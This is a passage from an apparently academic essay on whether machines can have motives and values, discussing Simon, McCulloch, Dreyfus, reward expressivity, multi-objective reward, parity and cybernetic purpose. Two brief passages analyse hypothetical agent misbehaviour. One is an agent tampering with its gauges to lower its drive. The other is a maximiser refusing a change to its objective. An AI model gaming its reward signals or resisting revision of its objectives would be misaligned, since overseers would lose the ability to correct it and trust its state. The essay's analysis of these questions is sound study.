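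This fits fear of falling off better than it fits attachment. The longer you have known a friend, the worse you are likely to feel when he dies. Simon could reply that an old friend's death is itself unfamiliar and interrupts more of your plans than an acquaintance's death. He conceded that the theory probably does not explain intense aesthetic emotion, such as what people feel when they listen to music.

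Music is one example of a wider problem, because Simon's interruption mechanism explains little about emotion that supports what someone is already doing. Neisser said that thinking never entirely loses its connection with emotion, but interruptions come and go. A mathematician who works on a proof all afternoon without interruption may be excited by it the whole time, and her excitement may keep her on the promising line of attack. Simon therefore answered the point about emotion less completely than the point about motives.

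The theory does make a testable connection between motives and attention. Simon used the word "motivation" for whatever controls attention at a given time, and he predicted that animals learn about what their current goals, or interruptions, make them attend to. A hungry rat in a maze can learn where it gets an electric shock, though this has nothing to do with finding food. If Simon was right, a hungrier rat should be harder to distract and so should learn less from events that might have interrupted it. A review of earlier experiments had found that learning without obvious reward or punishment happens mainly when irrelevant drives are low, which fits his theory.

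### How far the reply succeeds

Simon said that his paper was about human behaviour, not about what computers can do. But his theory explains how people manage several motives using only counters, thresholds, lists and tests, so it also describes in outline a machine with several motives. None of these parts needs to be made of neurons or any other special substance. If Neisser meant that no machine could serve more than one motive, Simon refuted him, though Simon agreed that the programs of 1963 served only one.

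It is much less clear that such a machine would value water. Simon's mechanisms deal with attention and, to some extent, choice, but he said he would largely ignore feelings. His machine values water and food if valuing is wanting, but if valuing is having a sentiment, the interrupt system would supply at most a small part of what is needed.

Some people would deny that the machine has motives. Margaret Boden, a philosopher who wrote widely on AI, argued in a lecture that no computer has motives as human beings do, and that robots will not take over, because they do not care. Conscious Entities' *meh bots* (2018), a blog post about the lecture, agrees that no current computer has anything really the same as human motivation, but complains that she does not explain convincingly why human motives are special or why computers could not have them. Simon's paper makes this complaint harder to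 ignore. If a machine has a drive that rises over time, takes over its attention and sends it looking for water, anyone who says it isn't really thirsty needs to explain what is missing.

One candidate is the feeling of thirst, and another is how the machine got its drives. In the illustration above, the designer gave the machine two needs and set each to interrupt at 12. If an engineer changed the thirst threshold to 24, the machine would start looking for water at hour 8 instead of hour 4, and it would not prefer either setting. Premise 3 of the argument against machine values is about where the drives come from, and giving the machine ten more would not help, because the designer would choose those too.

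However, nobody chooses their own thirst either. People differ more clearly from Simon's machine in what happens afterwards. A boy might practise the piano only to please his teacher, and at forty play every evening with nobody listening. Playing has become a new end for him, and it no longer depends on his wish to please. This is at least part of what Neisser meant by growth, which Simon left for another paper. Simon did include some learning, since new stimuli can come to interrupt, old ones can stop interrupting, and a goal can gain extra conditions, as it did for the cyclist. But he did not explain how a system could acquire a new need. So if machines differ from us in their motives, it may matter more that ours develop than that we have more of them.

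### Machines that form new motives

Later researchers tried to fill this gap. The philosopher Aaron Sloman, who worked on AI at the University of Sussex, had similar interests to Simon's but put more emphasis on where motives come from. In *Why robots will have emotions*, Sloman and Croucher (1981) described emotions as resulting from interactions between motives, beliefs and perceptions. Thinking that one of your motives has been fulfilled or violated, even in imagination, can disturb the processes that your other motives produce. So can triggering a "motive-generator", their term for a mechanism that gives rise to motives.

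Suppose a woman is trying to finish a report when she hears that heavy snow is falling on the road where her son is driving. Her wish for him to be safe and her new belief about the snow produce a new motive, to phone him. She decides against it because he shouldn't answer while driving. In a simple version of Simon's system, she would then work undisturbed until something else interrupted her. On Sloman and Croucher's account, the motive can keep disturbing her work even though it never controls what she does, which is closer to what we ordinarily mean by worry.

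The word "will" in their title is a prediction that robots with enough motives and beliefs will have emotions even if nobody tries to give them any. In an online discussion, Sloman (1990) agreed with another researcher's suggestion that emotions may emerge from the behaviours a system needs to survive in the real world. This is plausible if an emotion is a pattern of disturbance among motives, because any system with limited capacity and several urgent concerns will have conflicts to manage. It does not follow that the robot would feel anything. A robot with one job in a quiet warehouse might also have no conflicting motives, and therefore no emotions.

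Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, credited the basic features of their theory to Simon and to Sloman's earlier work. They thought these features were not hard to understand, but that existing theories needed to be extended to deal with the complexity of human motives. They described some of the states a motive can pass through, and detailed a domain in which to design an agent with some of the same features. This is more demanding than adding drives to a list, because a system that can postpone or reconsider a motive has to make decisions about the motive itself, whereas thirst in Simon's theory simply rises until it interrupts.

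By 2005 there was enough work of this kind for an AISB symposium, *Agents that Want and Like*, whose papers covered motivation, emotion and personality in robots. One, by Orlando Avila-García and Lola Cañamero, was about using hormone-like signals to alter perception in systems that select actions according to their motivations. Altering perception suggests an answer to the complaint that emotions as Simon describes them only interrupt. A robot's rising thirst could make it more sensitive to anything that looks like water, long before the thirst was strong enough to interrupt its current task. The need would then influence its behaviour all the time, as the mathematician's excitement does. Other researchers have given robots needs closer to those of a living body, which bears on whether valuing requires life.

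None of this fully answers the point about designers. Somebody also wrote the motive-generator, and if it contains the rule "when a child cries, form the goal of comforting the child", the robot's new motive comes from an old instruction. The designer may be unable to predict which motives a complicated system will form, but, as with the robot that learned to slide, this does not make them the system's own. On the other hand, human beings presumably form new motives through mechanisms they did not choose, so a mechanism's outside origin cannot be enough to show that the motives it produces are not the system's own.

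### Preferences that run in a circle

In 1945, well before Simon described his machine, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch published a paper showing that a system of competing aims need not minimise a single quantity. Two years earlier, he and Walter Pitts had described how networks of simplified nerve cells could carry out logical operations. The 1945 paper is relevant to a possible objection to machines like Simon's. Such a machine compares its needs and acts on the most urgent one, so a sceptic might say that perhaps it still has only one motive, which is to keep total urgency as low as possible.

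McCulloch's *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets* treats every purposive activity as a closed circuit, in which a disturbance travels through the nervous system and its effects return to where it began. McCulloch thought a scientific theory of value had to start from observed choices. To choose between two incompatible acts, an animal needs a circuit for each and a connection by which one inhibits the other. If eating inhibits sleeping whenever both are possible, the animal prefers eating.

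Suppose there are many circuits and each inhibits all those below it. The animal prefers one end to all the others and ranks one last, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. McCulloch called this a hierarchy of values, and said that asserting such a hierarchy means asserting that values are "magnitudes of some one kind". You can draw its wiring on a flat sheet of paper without crossing any lines.

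But nothing prevents the connections from running in a circle, so that A inhibits B, B inhibits C and C inhibits A. No scale of value can represent these preferences, because A would have to rank above B, B above C and C above A, which would put A above itself. The wiring for this net needs one crossing on a flat sheet but none on the surface of a ring doughnut. McCulloch calculated that six neurons are enough to build it. An animal with such a net has what he called a heterarchy of values, and nobody could predict its choices from a theory that assumes a single scale.

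McCulloch said that experiments in aesthetics, economics and conditioned reflexes had found circular preferences under constant conditions, but he did not cite any of them. Such preferences could arise if someone compared three flats by rent, size and quiet, and always preferred the flat that did better on two of the three. Suppose the order from best to worst is A, B, C on rent; B, C, A on size; and C, A, B on quiet. Flat A beats B on rent and quiet, B beats C on rent and size, and C beats A on size and quiet. The overall preference is circular even though each criterion ranks the flats consistently. A machine that used Simon's multiple criteria could easily do the same, depending on how its designer told it to combine them.

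Circular preferences are usually considered irrational because others can exploit whoever has them. If I have flat C and would pay a pound to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and another to swap A for C, I can end up where I started and three pounds poorer. McCulloch thought instead that the circle shows a consistency of a higher order. He was right that the behaviour is lawful and predictable from the wiring, but that does not make it reasonable, and a person who noticed that they were going round in circles would have grounds to reconsider.

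Circular preferences count against the sceptic whether or not they are reasonable. A machine that has them is not minimizing any single quantity, so its several aims cannot be reduced to one. They also count against the assumption that a machine's choices must always come from a utility function. Dreyfus makes a different objection, that human concerns are too indeterminate for any such function to capture. But McCulloch went further than his diagrams allow when he wrote that organisms live for their ends and appreciate them as something close to sacred. His circuits explain only how one end can take priority over another. An engineer could build the six-neuron net from a handful of electronic parts, and it would have three aims with no common scale, but it would be hard to believe that any of them mattered to it.

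## Whether one fixed objective can hold many values

Premise 2 of the argument against machine values is that valuing requires weighing things flexibly, which no fixed objective allows. Watanabe gave an early version of this idea. He described a person's system of values as "non-specific and quasi-emotive" and said a robot could only evaluate things by a table or a specific criterion.

Watanabe also believed that intelligence depends on values. Any set of observations fits infinitely many hypotheses, and people often narrow them down by loosely conceived criteria such as simplicity or elegance. He also argued that any two objects share as many properties as any other two. For example, in a group of two swans and a duckling, a property can be anything that picks out some of the birds or all of them. The swans then share exactly two properties, one that belongs only to them and one that belongs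 to all three birds. Each swan also shares exactly two with the duckling, for the same reason. The swans are more alike only if some properties count for more than others, and Watanabe thought that our values decide which ones do.

An engineer could reply that this only shows the need for weights, which a programmer can supply. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus similarly complains that Watanabe never shows why values are not just vague objectives, which a region on a quantitative scale could represent. For example, a program might give elegance a weight between 0.2 and 0.5 instead of exactly 0.3. Values would then differ from a utility function only in being less precise, and there would be no obvious reason why a machine could not have them.

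### What Dreyfus thought a list would miss

Dreyfus nevertheless agreed with Watanabe that there was an important difference. He thought that talk of "values" was a mistake because it treats what matters to us as one more property of objects, like hardness or colour. He held that human concerns organise the situation in which we notice objects in the first place. A woman hurrying to catch a train sees the station clock and the gaps in the crowd, and hardly notices the shop windows, without first taking in everything neutrally and scoring each item for relevance. A machine's list of objectives, by contrast, has only an arbitrary relation to the alternatives it faces, so the program has to consult the list at set intervals to measure its progress.

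That was a fair description of the problem-solving programs of the time, but it fits a robot trained by reward less well. Training changes the connections in the robot's network, and so changes which features of the world the network responds to. By the end, loose gravel may greatly affect how the robot walks while the gravel's colour has no effect, though the robot consults no list of objectives as it goes. Dreyfus could say that responding to gravel is not the same as experiencing it as slippery, but that objection is about experience and would apply equally to a machine with no fixed objective.

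Dreyfus also argued that a table of values has to be specific in advance, while human concerns need only be as specific as the situation demands. Someone who wants to live somewhere quiet may have no opinion on whether church bells count as noise until she views a house next to a church. A vague weight on quietness would not capture this, because she hasn't settled what quietness includes or how much she cares about it. To write her preference as an ordinary utility function, somebody would have to decide about bells, wind chimes and the neighbours' pianos before she had thought about any of them. Heylighen raises a related objection, that nobody could compute a complete utility function.

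In the last part of his case, Dreyfus argues that when we first feel a need, we do not know what it is a need for, and we search until something relieves our discomfort. We then think this was what we needed all along. Dreyfus follows the philosopher Samuel Todes in calling this a creative discovery. A man who falls in love comes to need a particular woman he did not need before, and he then sees his earlier life as having lacked her. If this is right, even a perfect observer could not have found his need for her among his earlier preferences, because it did not exist yet. The observer might have found a general need for affection, but that need did not determine who would satisfy it.

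Dreyfus concludes that a digital machine cannot simulate such needs, because it only passes through a series of determinate states. But a determinate state can represent something unsettled, just as a clearly printed advertisement for "a quiet house" leaves the question of bells open. A programmer could also give a robot a need for company that anyone can satisfy for the first month, with a rule that afterwards only the person who satisfied it best can do so. During that month, nothing about the robot alone determines whom it will need. Afterwards it needs one particular person, although the rule has not changed. This would be a poor imitation of love, but it has the structure that Dreyfus thought a digital machine could not have.

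He was more cautious about machines that learn. He said he was arguing against attempts to program a computer with fully formed adult intelligence. He thought that whether a computer could start like a child and learn gradually depended on what part indeterminate needs play in learning.

### Two needs in one formula

Some flexible weighing requires no new needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose that an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings an animal's body closer to its ideal condition. Homeostasis is the body's regulation of variables such as temperature and glucose, each of which has an ideal level, or set point. The animal's "drive" is its combined distance from all its set points, and its reward is the fall in drive.

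The full formula for drive has two adjustable exponents, which have to fall within certain limits to fit what researchers know about animals' behaviour. A simplified version with two needs, each with a set point of 10, is enough to show how it works:

drive = (10 − food)² + (10 − water)²

Suppose a meal adds 3 to food and a drink adds 2 to water. When food is at 4 and water at 8, the drive is 36 + 4, or 40. A meal would raise food to 7 and reduce the drive to 13, which gives a reward of 27. A drink would reduce the drive only to 36, which gives a reward of 4. When food is at 9 and water at 4, the drive is 37. A meal would now take food past its set point and raise the drive to 40, while a drink would reduce it to 17.

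| Food | Water | Drive | Reward for a meal | Reward for a drink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 40 | 27 | 4 |
| 9 | 4 | 37 | −3 | 20 |

So the animal prefers the meal when it is hungry and the drink when it is thirsty, even though the formula stays the same. Meals also become less rewarding as the animal eats. If its food level starts at 4, the first meal gives a reward of 27, the second 9 and the third −9.

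An agent with this kind of objective can prepare for needs it does not have yet. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals were given a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal, apparently because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Simulated agents rewarded only for reducing drive learned to do the same. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* extends the approach to eating over longer periods.

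An agent built on the simplified formula tries to increase one number, but it has two aims, because it drinks if its water runs low and eats if its food runs low. Having a low drive is the same thing as having food and water both near 10, so eating and drinking aren't means to a separate aim of lowering the drive. If the agent learned to tamper with its gauges so that they read 10 when it had no food or water, its drive could be low without either, but it would still have two gauges to keep near 10.

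How the agent adds up rewards over time also affects what it aims at. Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising total reward also minimises an animal's total deviation from its set points, provided the animal discounts, or counts later amounts for less. If it doesn't discount, rises and falls in drive cancel out, and total reward depends only on the drive at the start and finish. An animal whose drive went from 40 to 4 would earn a total reward of 36 whether it ate immediately or nearly starved first. Two designers could therefore agree on how bad hunger and thirst are at any moment and still build agents that behave very differently.

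### Values that depend on more than the present moment

Hunger and thirst are easy to write into a formula because the value of food or water depends on the animal's current condition. Some other things people value depend on what happened earlier, or on how several actions fit together. This is a problem for the reward hypothesis, Sutton's suggestion that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal.

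*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) investigates which tasks a designer could convey to a learner by reward alone. A Markov reward depends on the learner's current situation and action (and perhaps the situation that results), but not on its earlier history. A policy specifies one action for each situation, and one kind of task the paper considers is a set of acceptable policies. In the paper's main sense, a reward expresses such a task if all the acceptable policies earn the same total and every other policy earns less. Abel and colleagues prove that no Markov reward can express certain tasks, even in an environment with only two situations and two actions.

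To make their example concrete, suppose a robot goes back and forth between two rooms. Each room has a red button and a blue button, and the robot presses one on every visit. The designer wants it to press a different colour in each room, but doesn't care which colour it presses in which. The acceptable policies are red-blue and blue-red, and the unacceptable ones are red-red and blue-blue.

Ignoring discounting, a policy earns in each round the reward for its button in one room plus the reward for its button in the other. Red-blue and blue-red together earn the reward for each of the four buttons once, and so do red-red and blue-blue. The two totals are equal, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than both unacceptable ones. Discounting makes no difference, because it reduces the rewards in a given room by the same factors whatever the robot presses.

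Some tasks fail only if every acceptable policy must earn the same reward. Suppose the designer allows every policy except blue-blue. If the three acceptable policies had to earn the same, red and blue would have to earn the same in each room, and blue-blue would then do as well as the others. But if the acceptable policies only have to beat blue-blue, the designer can give a reward of 1 for red and 0 for blue. Red-red then earns 2 per round, the mixed policies earn 1 and blue-blue earns 0.

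Fairness has much the same structure as the button task. Either of two prison sentences might be reasonable for a crime, but a judge who gives one to the first offender should give the same one to a second offender in a matching case. A scoring method cannot capture this if it ignores earlier sentences. Promises are similar, since whether I ought to be at the station at noon may depend on what I said yesterday.

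Rewards also cannot distinguish between policies that differ only in situations the learner never reaches. Two robots that differ only in whether they would rescue a child from a locked room earn the same reward if neither ever faces that situation. People care about such differences. Most of us want friends who would help in an emergency, even if there never is one.

Abel and colleagues also prove that a task may be expressible in each of several environments although no single reward function expresses it in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where the robot will work may therefore be unable to convey the task with a single reward. To estimate how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 sets of acceptable policies at random for each kind of small environment they tested. In nearly all cases some of the tasks were inexpressible, and the proportion grew as the acceptable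 policies became more different from one another. But a random set of policies is rarely what anybody would want, so we can infer little about human values from these proportions.

The obvious remedy for the button task is to give the robot a memory. The designer can then pay it 1 whenever it presses a different colour from last time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show how general this remedy is. They start with preferences between possible histories, and between gambles over histories, and consider four conditions from the economic theory of choice:

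- Completeness: for any two options, you prefer one or are indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: your preference between A and B stays the same if you mix each with the same chance of C.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a utility function represents your preferences if and only if they satisfy these conditions. The reward for each event can then be how much it changes the utility of the whole history so far. The objective is fixed and uses one number, although calculating the reward may require a complete memory of the past.

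Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition to get a reward that needs no memory. Roughly, putting the same event at the start of two possible futures may shrink the difference in value between them, but must not reverse it. The button task violates this condition, because blue is better in the second room if the robot pressed red in the first, and red is better if it pressed blue. Preferences over histories must satisfy all five conditions for a Markov reward to represent them. Abel and colleagues' result on the button task is therefore a limit on rewards without memory, and does not rule out a fixed objective that expresses the same preference.

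The robots outside the locked room are different. Bowling and colleagues assume that two policies are equally good if they produce the same histories, so on their view a preference between these robots is not a goal. Someone who values a friend's loyalty as well as the help it brings has reason to reject that assumption. A partial solution is to test the robots in simulated emergencies, so that the difference between them shows up in their histories.

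### Whether reward should be a single number

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) defend a different hypothesis, that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that wanted only to avoid hunger would still have to recognise good nuts, remember where it had buried them and mislead other squirrels about the hiding place. They also cite AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go with a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing, and discovered new openings. Even if they are right, this would only show that one goal can lead to many abilities, since a squirrel with all of these abilities might still care only about avoiding hunger.

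Silver and colleagues also claim that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that some trade-offs do not fit a weighted sum, and recommend giving the agent a separate number for each objective. Suppose a delivery company compares three routes. One scores 10 for safety and 0 for speed, another scores 0 and 10, and a compromise scores 4 on both. If safety and speed each have a weight of one half, the extreme routes get 5 and the compromise gets 4. With any other weights that add up to 1, one of the extreme routes gets more than 5 and the compromise still gets 4. So a company that uses a weighted sum will never choose the compromise, even if it is the only acceptable route.

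But a single number need not be a weighted sum. If the manager rates each route by the lower of its two scores, the compromise gets 4 and the others get 0. A single number can also capture the button task, though not if it is a sum of separate rewards for separate moments. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a designer can always characterise a set of acceptable policies with several Markov rewards, if not with one. In the two rooms, one reward could count red presses and another blue presses, and the designer could require at least one of each per round. This is the same as requiring a single number, the smaller of the two counts, to be at least one.

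Vamplew and colleagues have a better example in lexicographic preferences, which rank options the way a dictionary orders words. Someone who puts safety first in this way compares routes by speed only when they are equally safe. If safety and speed both vary continuously, giving each route a single number cannot reproduce this ranking. Each level of safety would need its own stretch of the number line for routes of different speeds, but a continuous scale has more levels than the number line has non-overlapping stretches.

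If the scores come in steps, as they do in a digital computer, a single number can represent a strict priority of safety over speed. With speed between 0 and 999, the programmer can multiply the safety score by 1,000 and add the speed. But this works only when the outcomes are certain. A 1 in 2,000 chance of losing a point of safety lowers the expected total by half a point, so the program would take that risk for one more point of speed. Someone with a strictly lexicographic preference, who would not trade any safety for speed, would refuse. Probably few people have such preferences, since most of us accept a very small risk of death to drive to a restaurant.

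Limits on average risk can also violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues show for problems where an agent must maximise one reward while keeping another above a threshold. Suppose plan A earns a reward of 1 and is exactly at the safety limit, plan B earns 5 but exceeds the limit by one unit, and plan C earns nothing but is one unit inside it. Taken alone, A is better than B, because B breaks the rule. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent follows C or one of the other two plans. If the other plan is B, the average risk is exactly at the limit and the average reward is 2.5. If it is A, the average reward is only 0.5. B is now the better choice, although independence requires that mixing both plans with C leave their ranking unchanged. One could reply that such a rule expresses concern for safety poorly, since it lets a safe plan offset a dangerous one.

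Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that a single signal could not combine pain and hunger, because pain demands an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days. They cite evidence that a region at the front of the brain gives food a higher value when an animal is hungry, and drink a higher value when it is thirsty, which they see as a limitation of any single-objective account. This argument is weak, because Keramati and Gutkin's fixed formula produces the same change in the relative value of food and water.

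Their case for separate scores is stronger when the objectives change. Suppose a robot's reward is the sum of its scores for speed and saving energy, and it sees only the total. One method earns 5 for speed and 2 for energy, and another earns 2 for speed and 5 for energy, so both total 7. If the owner decides that energy should count double, the energy-saving method is worth 12 and the fast one only 9. The robot cannot work this out from past totals, but it could have switched immediately if it had recorded the two scores separately.

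Vamplew and colleagues think that keeping the scores separate would also help a system recognise trade-offs it has never faced and refer them to a person. They imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to choose between animal safety and production. Defenders of a single reward can say that an agent might learn to keep separate scores on its own, as evolved animals do. Vamplew and colleagues accept that this is conceivable, but think it more practical for designers to build in the separate scores from the start.

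### Options that no number can rank

A utility function implies that, of any two options, one is better or they are equally good. *The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) argues that two options can instead be "on a par". Suppose Amira can become a teacher or a solicitor, and after careful thought judges neither career better than the other. If they were equally good, an extra £100 a year would make teaching better. But even with the extra £100 she judges neither career better, so they are not equally good. No assignment of numbers fits these judgments. If both careers score 50, teaching with the extra £100 scores more than 50 and so ranks above law.

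This argument by small improvements does not show that the careers are on a par. Boot defends the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that it supports incomparability instead. Chang argues that such options can be compared, using what she calls a chain of small differences. A great composer is clearly a better artist than a dreadful sculptor, so the two are comparable. We can then imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, until we reach a great one. If a tiny improvement can never make a comparable pair incomparable, the composer must also be comparable with the great sculptor.

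Boot rejects the premise about tiny improvements. *Heaps and Chains* (Elson 2014) argues that the chain exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with". Similarly, taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but it would be a mistake to conclude that a single grain is a heap.

This dispute has limited bearing on a machine's objective, because Amira's preferences violate completeness whether the careers are on a par or incomparable, and so no single utility function represents them. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that having no preference differs from being indifferent, and point to the economist Robert Aumann's work on utility without completeness.

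A fixed rule can leave options unranked if it uses a range of weights. Suppose a program scores teaching 8 for meaning and 4 for income, and law 4 for meaning and 8 for income. The weight on meaning can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and income gets the rest. The program ranks one career above another only if that career scores higher at every weight in the range. Teaching scores 6.4 to law's 5.6 when meaning is weighted at 0.6, and the scores are reversed at 0.4, so the program ranks neither first. If a small pay rise takes teaching's income score to 4.1, law still scores higher at 0.4, and the careers remain unranked. But the program correctly ranks teaching with the rise above teaching without it. This is close to the region on a quantitative scale that Dreyfus mentioned in criticizing Watanabe.

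Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, is more pessimistic about current designs and argues that agents built to optimise several objectives at once are structurally unable to identify incommensurable options. One difficulty is that these agents often look for options that no other option beats on every objective, and many choices between such options are easy. If one job pays £20,000 more than another but adds a minute to the commute, neither is better in both respects, but few people would hesitate. A range of weights separates this case from Amira's, but only if the range roughly matches the weights that people would accept, which the designer has to learn from them. Wang identifies a serious problem for designers, but it does not follow that a fixed objective must rank everything.

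Parity may be especially hard for robots, according to Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023), because it is not transitive. Law is on a par with teaching, and also with slightly better-paid teaching, but the better-paid teaching job is better than the other. The program with a range of weights already has this pattern, so it is easy to represent, but acting on it is riskier. If the program treats any swap between unranked options as harmless, it might exchange the better-paid teaching job for law, and then law for the worse-paid teaching job. To avoid this, it could store the options it has given up and reject anything worse than one of them.

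Chang herself is concerned with what machines do to our values when they choose for us. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she said that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par is a kind of distortion, and that acting on it at scale becomes misalignment. Her solution is to build machines that recognise hard choices and present them to us, which she said would be expensive. A fixed objective does not rule this out, because "ask a person whenever the range of weights gives no answer" is itself a fixed rule.

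Chang's view of what people should do with these choices poses a greater challenge to machine values. In the *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, she distinguishes committing to an option from drifting into it. By committing to Harry, who was on a par with Tom and Dick, you put yourself behind him and make him the best person for you to spend your life with. The write-up describes this as something machines can never do, and Laitinen and Sahlgren also deny that fully autonomous robots could use such a power. Chang's lover closely resembles Dreyfus's man in love, except that the lover makes a decision rather than discovering a need.

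A program could copy the outward pattern of commitment. After picking law, it could narrow its weight for meaning to between 0.4 and 0.45, so that law would win from then on and income would count for more in its later choices. Chang might reply that adjusting a number is not putting yourself behind anything. She may be right, but the program is still flexible, because it changes what it prefers as a result of its own choice, as people do. It seems to lack whatever makes a commitment somebody's own, which is a matter for premise 3.

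### One number, one aim and an unrevisable objective

A machine that maximises one number can still have several aims, as the hungry and thirsty agent does. A chess program keeps many numbers, such as scores for king safety and pawn structure, but its only aim is to win. Simon's point that a single goal can include many criteria is another reason not to infer how many aims a system has from how its designer wrote them down.

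Premise 2 is most plausible on the question of whether the system can revise its objective, which neither of these features settles. The agent with a set point of 10 for food will eat more or less as its condition changes, but it cannot decide that 10 is the wrong level to aim for. A person can fast for Ramadan, go on hunger strike or conclude that she has been eating for comfort. Dreyfus similarly wrote that people can modify and override even their instinctual needs.

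One could add a rule that lowers the set point when the agent has a desert to cross. A defender of premise 2 would answer that this rule is now the real objective, and that it is just as fixed. But people may have the same problem. Someone who gives up meat on moral grounds judges one thing she values in light of others. She may revise those later, but she never judges all her values at once without relying on any of them. A machine could have several objectives arranged in the same way, each open to revision in light of the rest, with none permanently overriding the others. Its program would stay fixed but could still change every one of its objectives.

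An agent can be flexible in everyday choices and still be unwilling to revise its objective. Suppose someone offers to change the hungry agent's set point for food from 10 to 6. The agent can predict that it would then keep its food at 6, which by its present formula means a permanent drive of 16 from hunger alone. If it chooses by that formula, it will refuse. A designer who wants an agent to reconsider its objective must deliberately design for this, because an ordinary maximiser will usually count a change of objective as a loss.

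So premise 2 is false as it stands, because a machine with a fixed objective can weigh several aims flexibly. The weaker claim that a machine which could never question its objective would lack something human adults have is more plausible. But valuing probably doesn't require this ability. A dog may be devoted to its owner for years without ever considering whether it should be, and most people would still say that the owner matters to the dog.

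## Whose purpose a machine's function serves

According to premise 3, a machine's function comes from outside it, so its aims are not its own. Most people would accept that the function of a thermostat or a can opener comes from outside it. The inference about aims is harder to defend, because a function is different from an aim, and it is not obvious why the origin of a thing's function should determine whose aims it has.

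### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project was not a success, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the gap between the current state and some other state.

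*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classifies behaviour by what a thing does to its surroundings and what they do to it, ignoring what the thing is made of. Behaviour is any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. It is active if the thing supplies the energy itself, which a thrown stone does not. Active behaviour is purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. The paper is mainly about purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, where signals from the goal correct the thing's course.

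"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" denies that all machines are purposeful. The makers of a roulette wheel want it to behave randomly. A clock has the function its designer intended, but its hands do not move towards any final condition. Someone can use a gun for a purpose, but can just as easily fire it at random. A torpedo that seeks its target has an aim as well as a function, and the paper calls its purpose intrinsic.

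Feedback can also make an error grow. Suppose a torpedo is pointing 10 degrees to the right of a ship. If each correction turns it by 1.5 times its error, it will next point 5 degrees to the left, then 2.5 to the right, and will soon be on course. If each correction turns it by 2.5 times its error, it will point 15 degrees to the left, then 22.5 to the right, and miss. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed similar growing swings in patients with disease of the cerebellum, who spill a glass of water as they bring it to their mouths. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback, and they thought that the same analysis of behaviour could apply to machines and organisms.

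Their account also removes an old worry that purposes require the future to cause the past. The torpedo turns because of its present error, whether or not it ever hits anything.

### Boulders and marbles

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the American philosopher Richard Taylor objected that the definitions exclude far too little. Under them, a motionless object counts as behaving if the things around it are moving. The definition of a goal seems equally loose. A boulder that rolls down a hill and stops against a tree ends up in a definite spatial relation to the tree, but it did not have the goal of getting there. Taylor also suggested that it is hard to identify an inanimate process's goal without tacitly relying on human purposes. Perhaps we say that the torpedo's goal is to reach the ship, and not to use up its fuel, only because we know what navies want.

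Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's objections to the original paper in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of a car chasing a man down a road if sensors and mechanical controls steered it instead of a driver. It would make little difference to the man, who has to jump out of the way in either case. But it would matter to the police, because they would want to know who was trying to kill him, and naming the steering mechanism would not satisfy them.

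The boulder is fairly easy to exclude because it does not drive itself and would not change course to hit the tree if someone moved it. The same kind of test helps to identify a torpedo's goal without asking the navy. The torpedo turns when the ship turns, but it does not change course to use up leftover fuel, which suggests that its goal is to reach the ship rather than to burn fuel. The test can also show that the goal differs from what the navy wanted. A torpedo that steers by sound may pass a quiet ship and chase a noisy decoy, so its goal is to reach the source of the noise even though its function is to sink ships.

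A marble in a bowl is harder to exclude from the systems that have goals. Philosophers who developed the feedback account looked for two signs of a goal. A system's behaviour is plastic if it can reach the same state from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent if it makes up for disturbances. Bedau observes in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that the marble passes both tests. It rolls to the bottom from any side and returns there if someone pushes it. If a goal is only a state that a system tends towards and returns to after a disturbance, the marble has a goal.

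The usual reply is that the marble is too simple, and the philosopher Ernest Nagel and others proposed further conditions to exclude it. Bedau argues that none of them works. One could require at least two independent forces that restore the state. The water in a mammal's blood passes this test, because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, which keeps the concentration near 90%. But a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath it passes too. One could add that the two forces must be coordinated, but then the kidneys and muscles would fail the test, because each responds only to the concentration of water in the blood. Requiring a complicated chain of causes does not help either. Bedau imagines a pendulum hanging from a rubber band whose length depends on the temperature, which depends in turn on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge, and this pendulum still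 has no goal.

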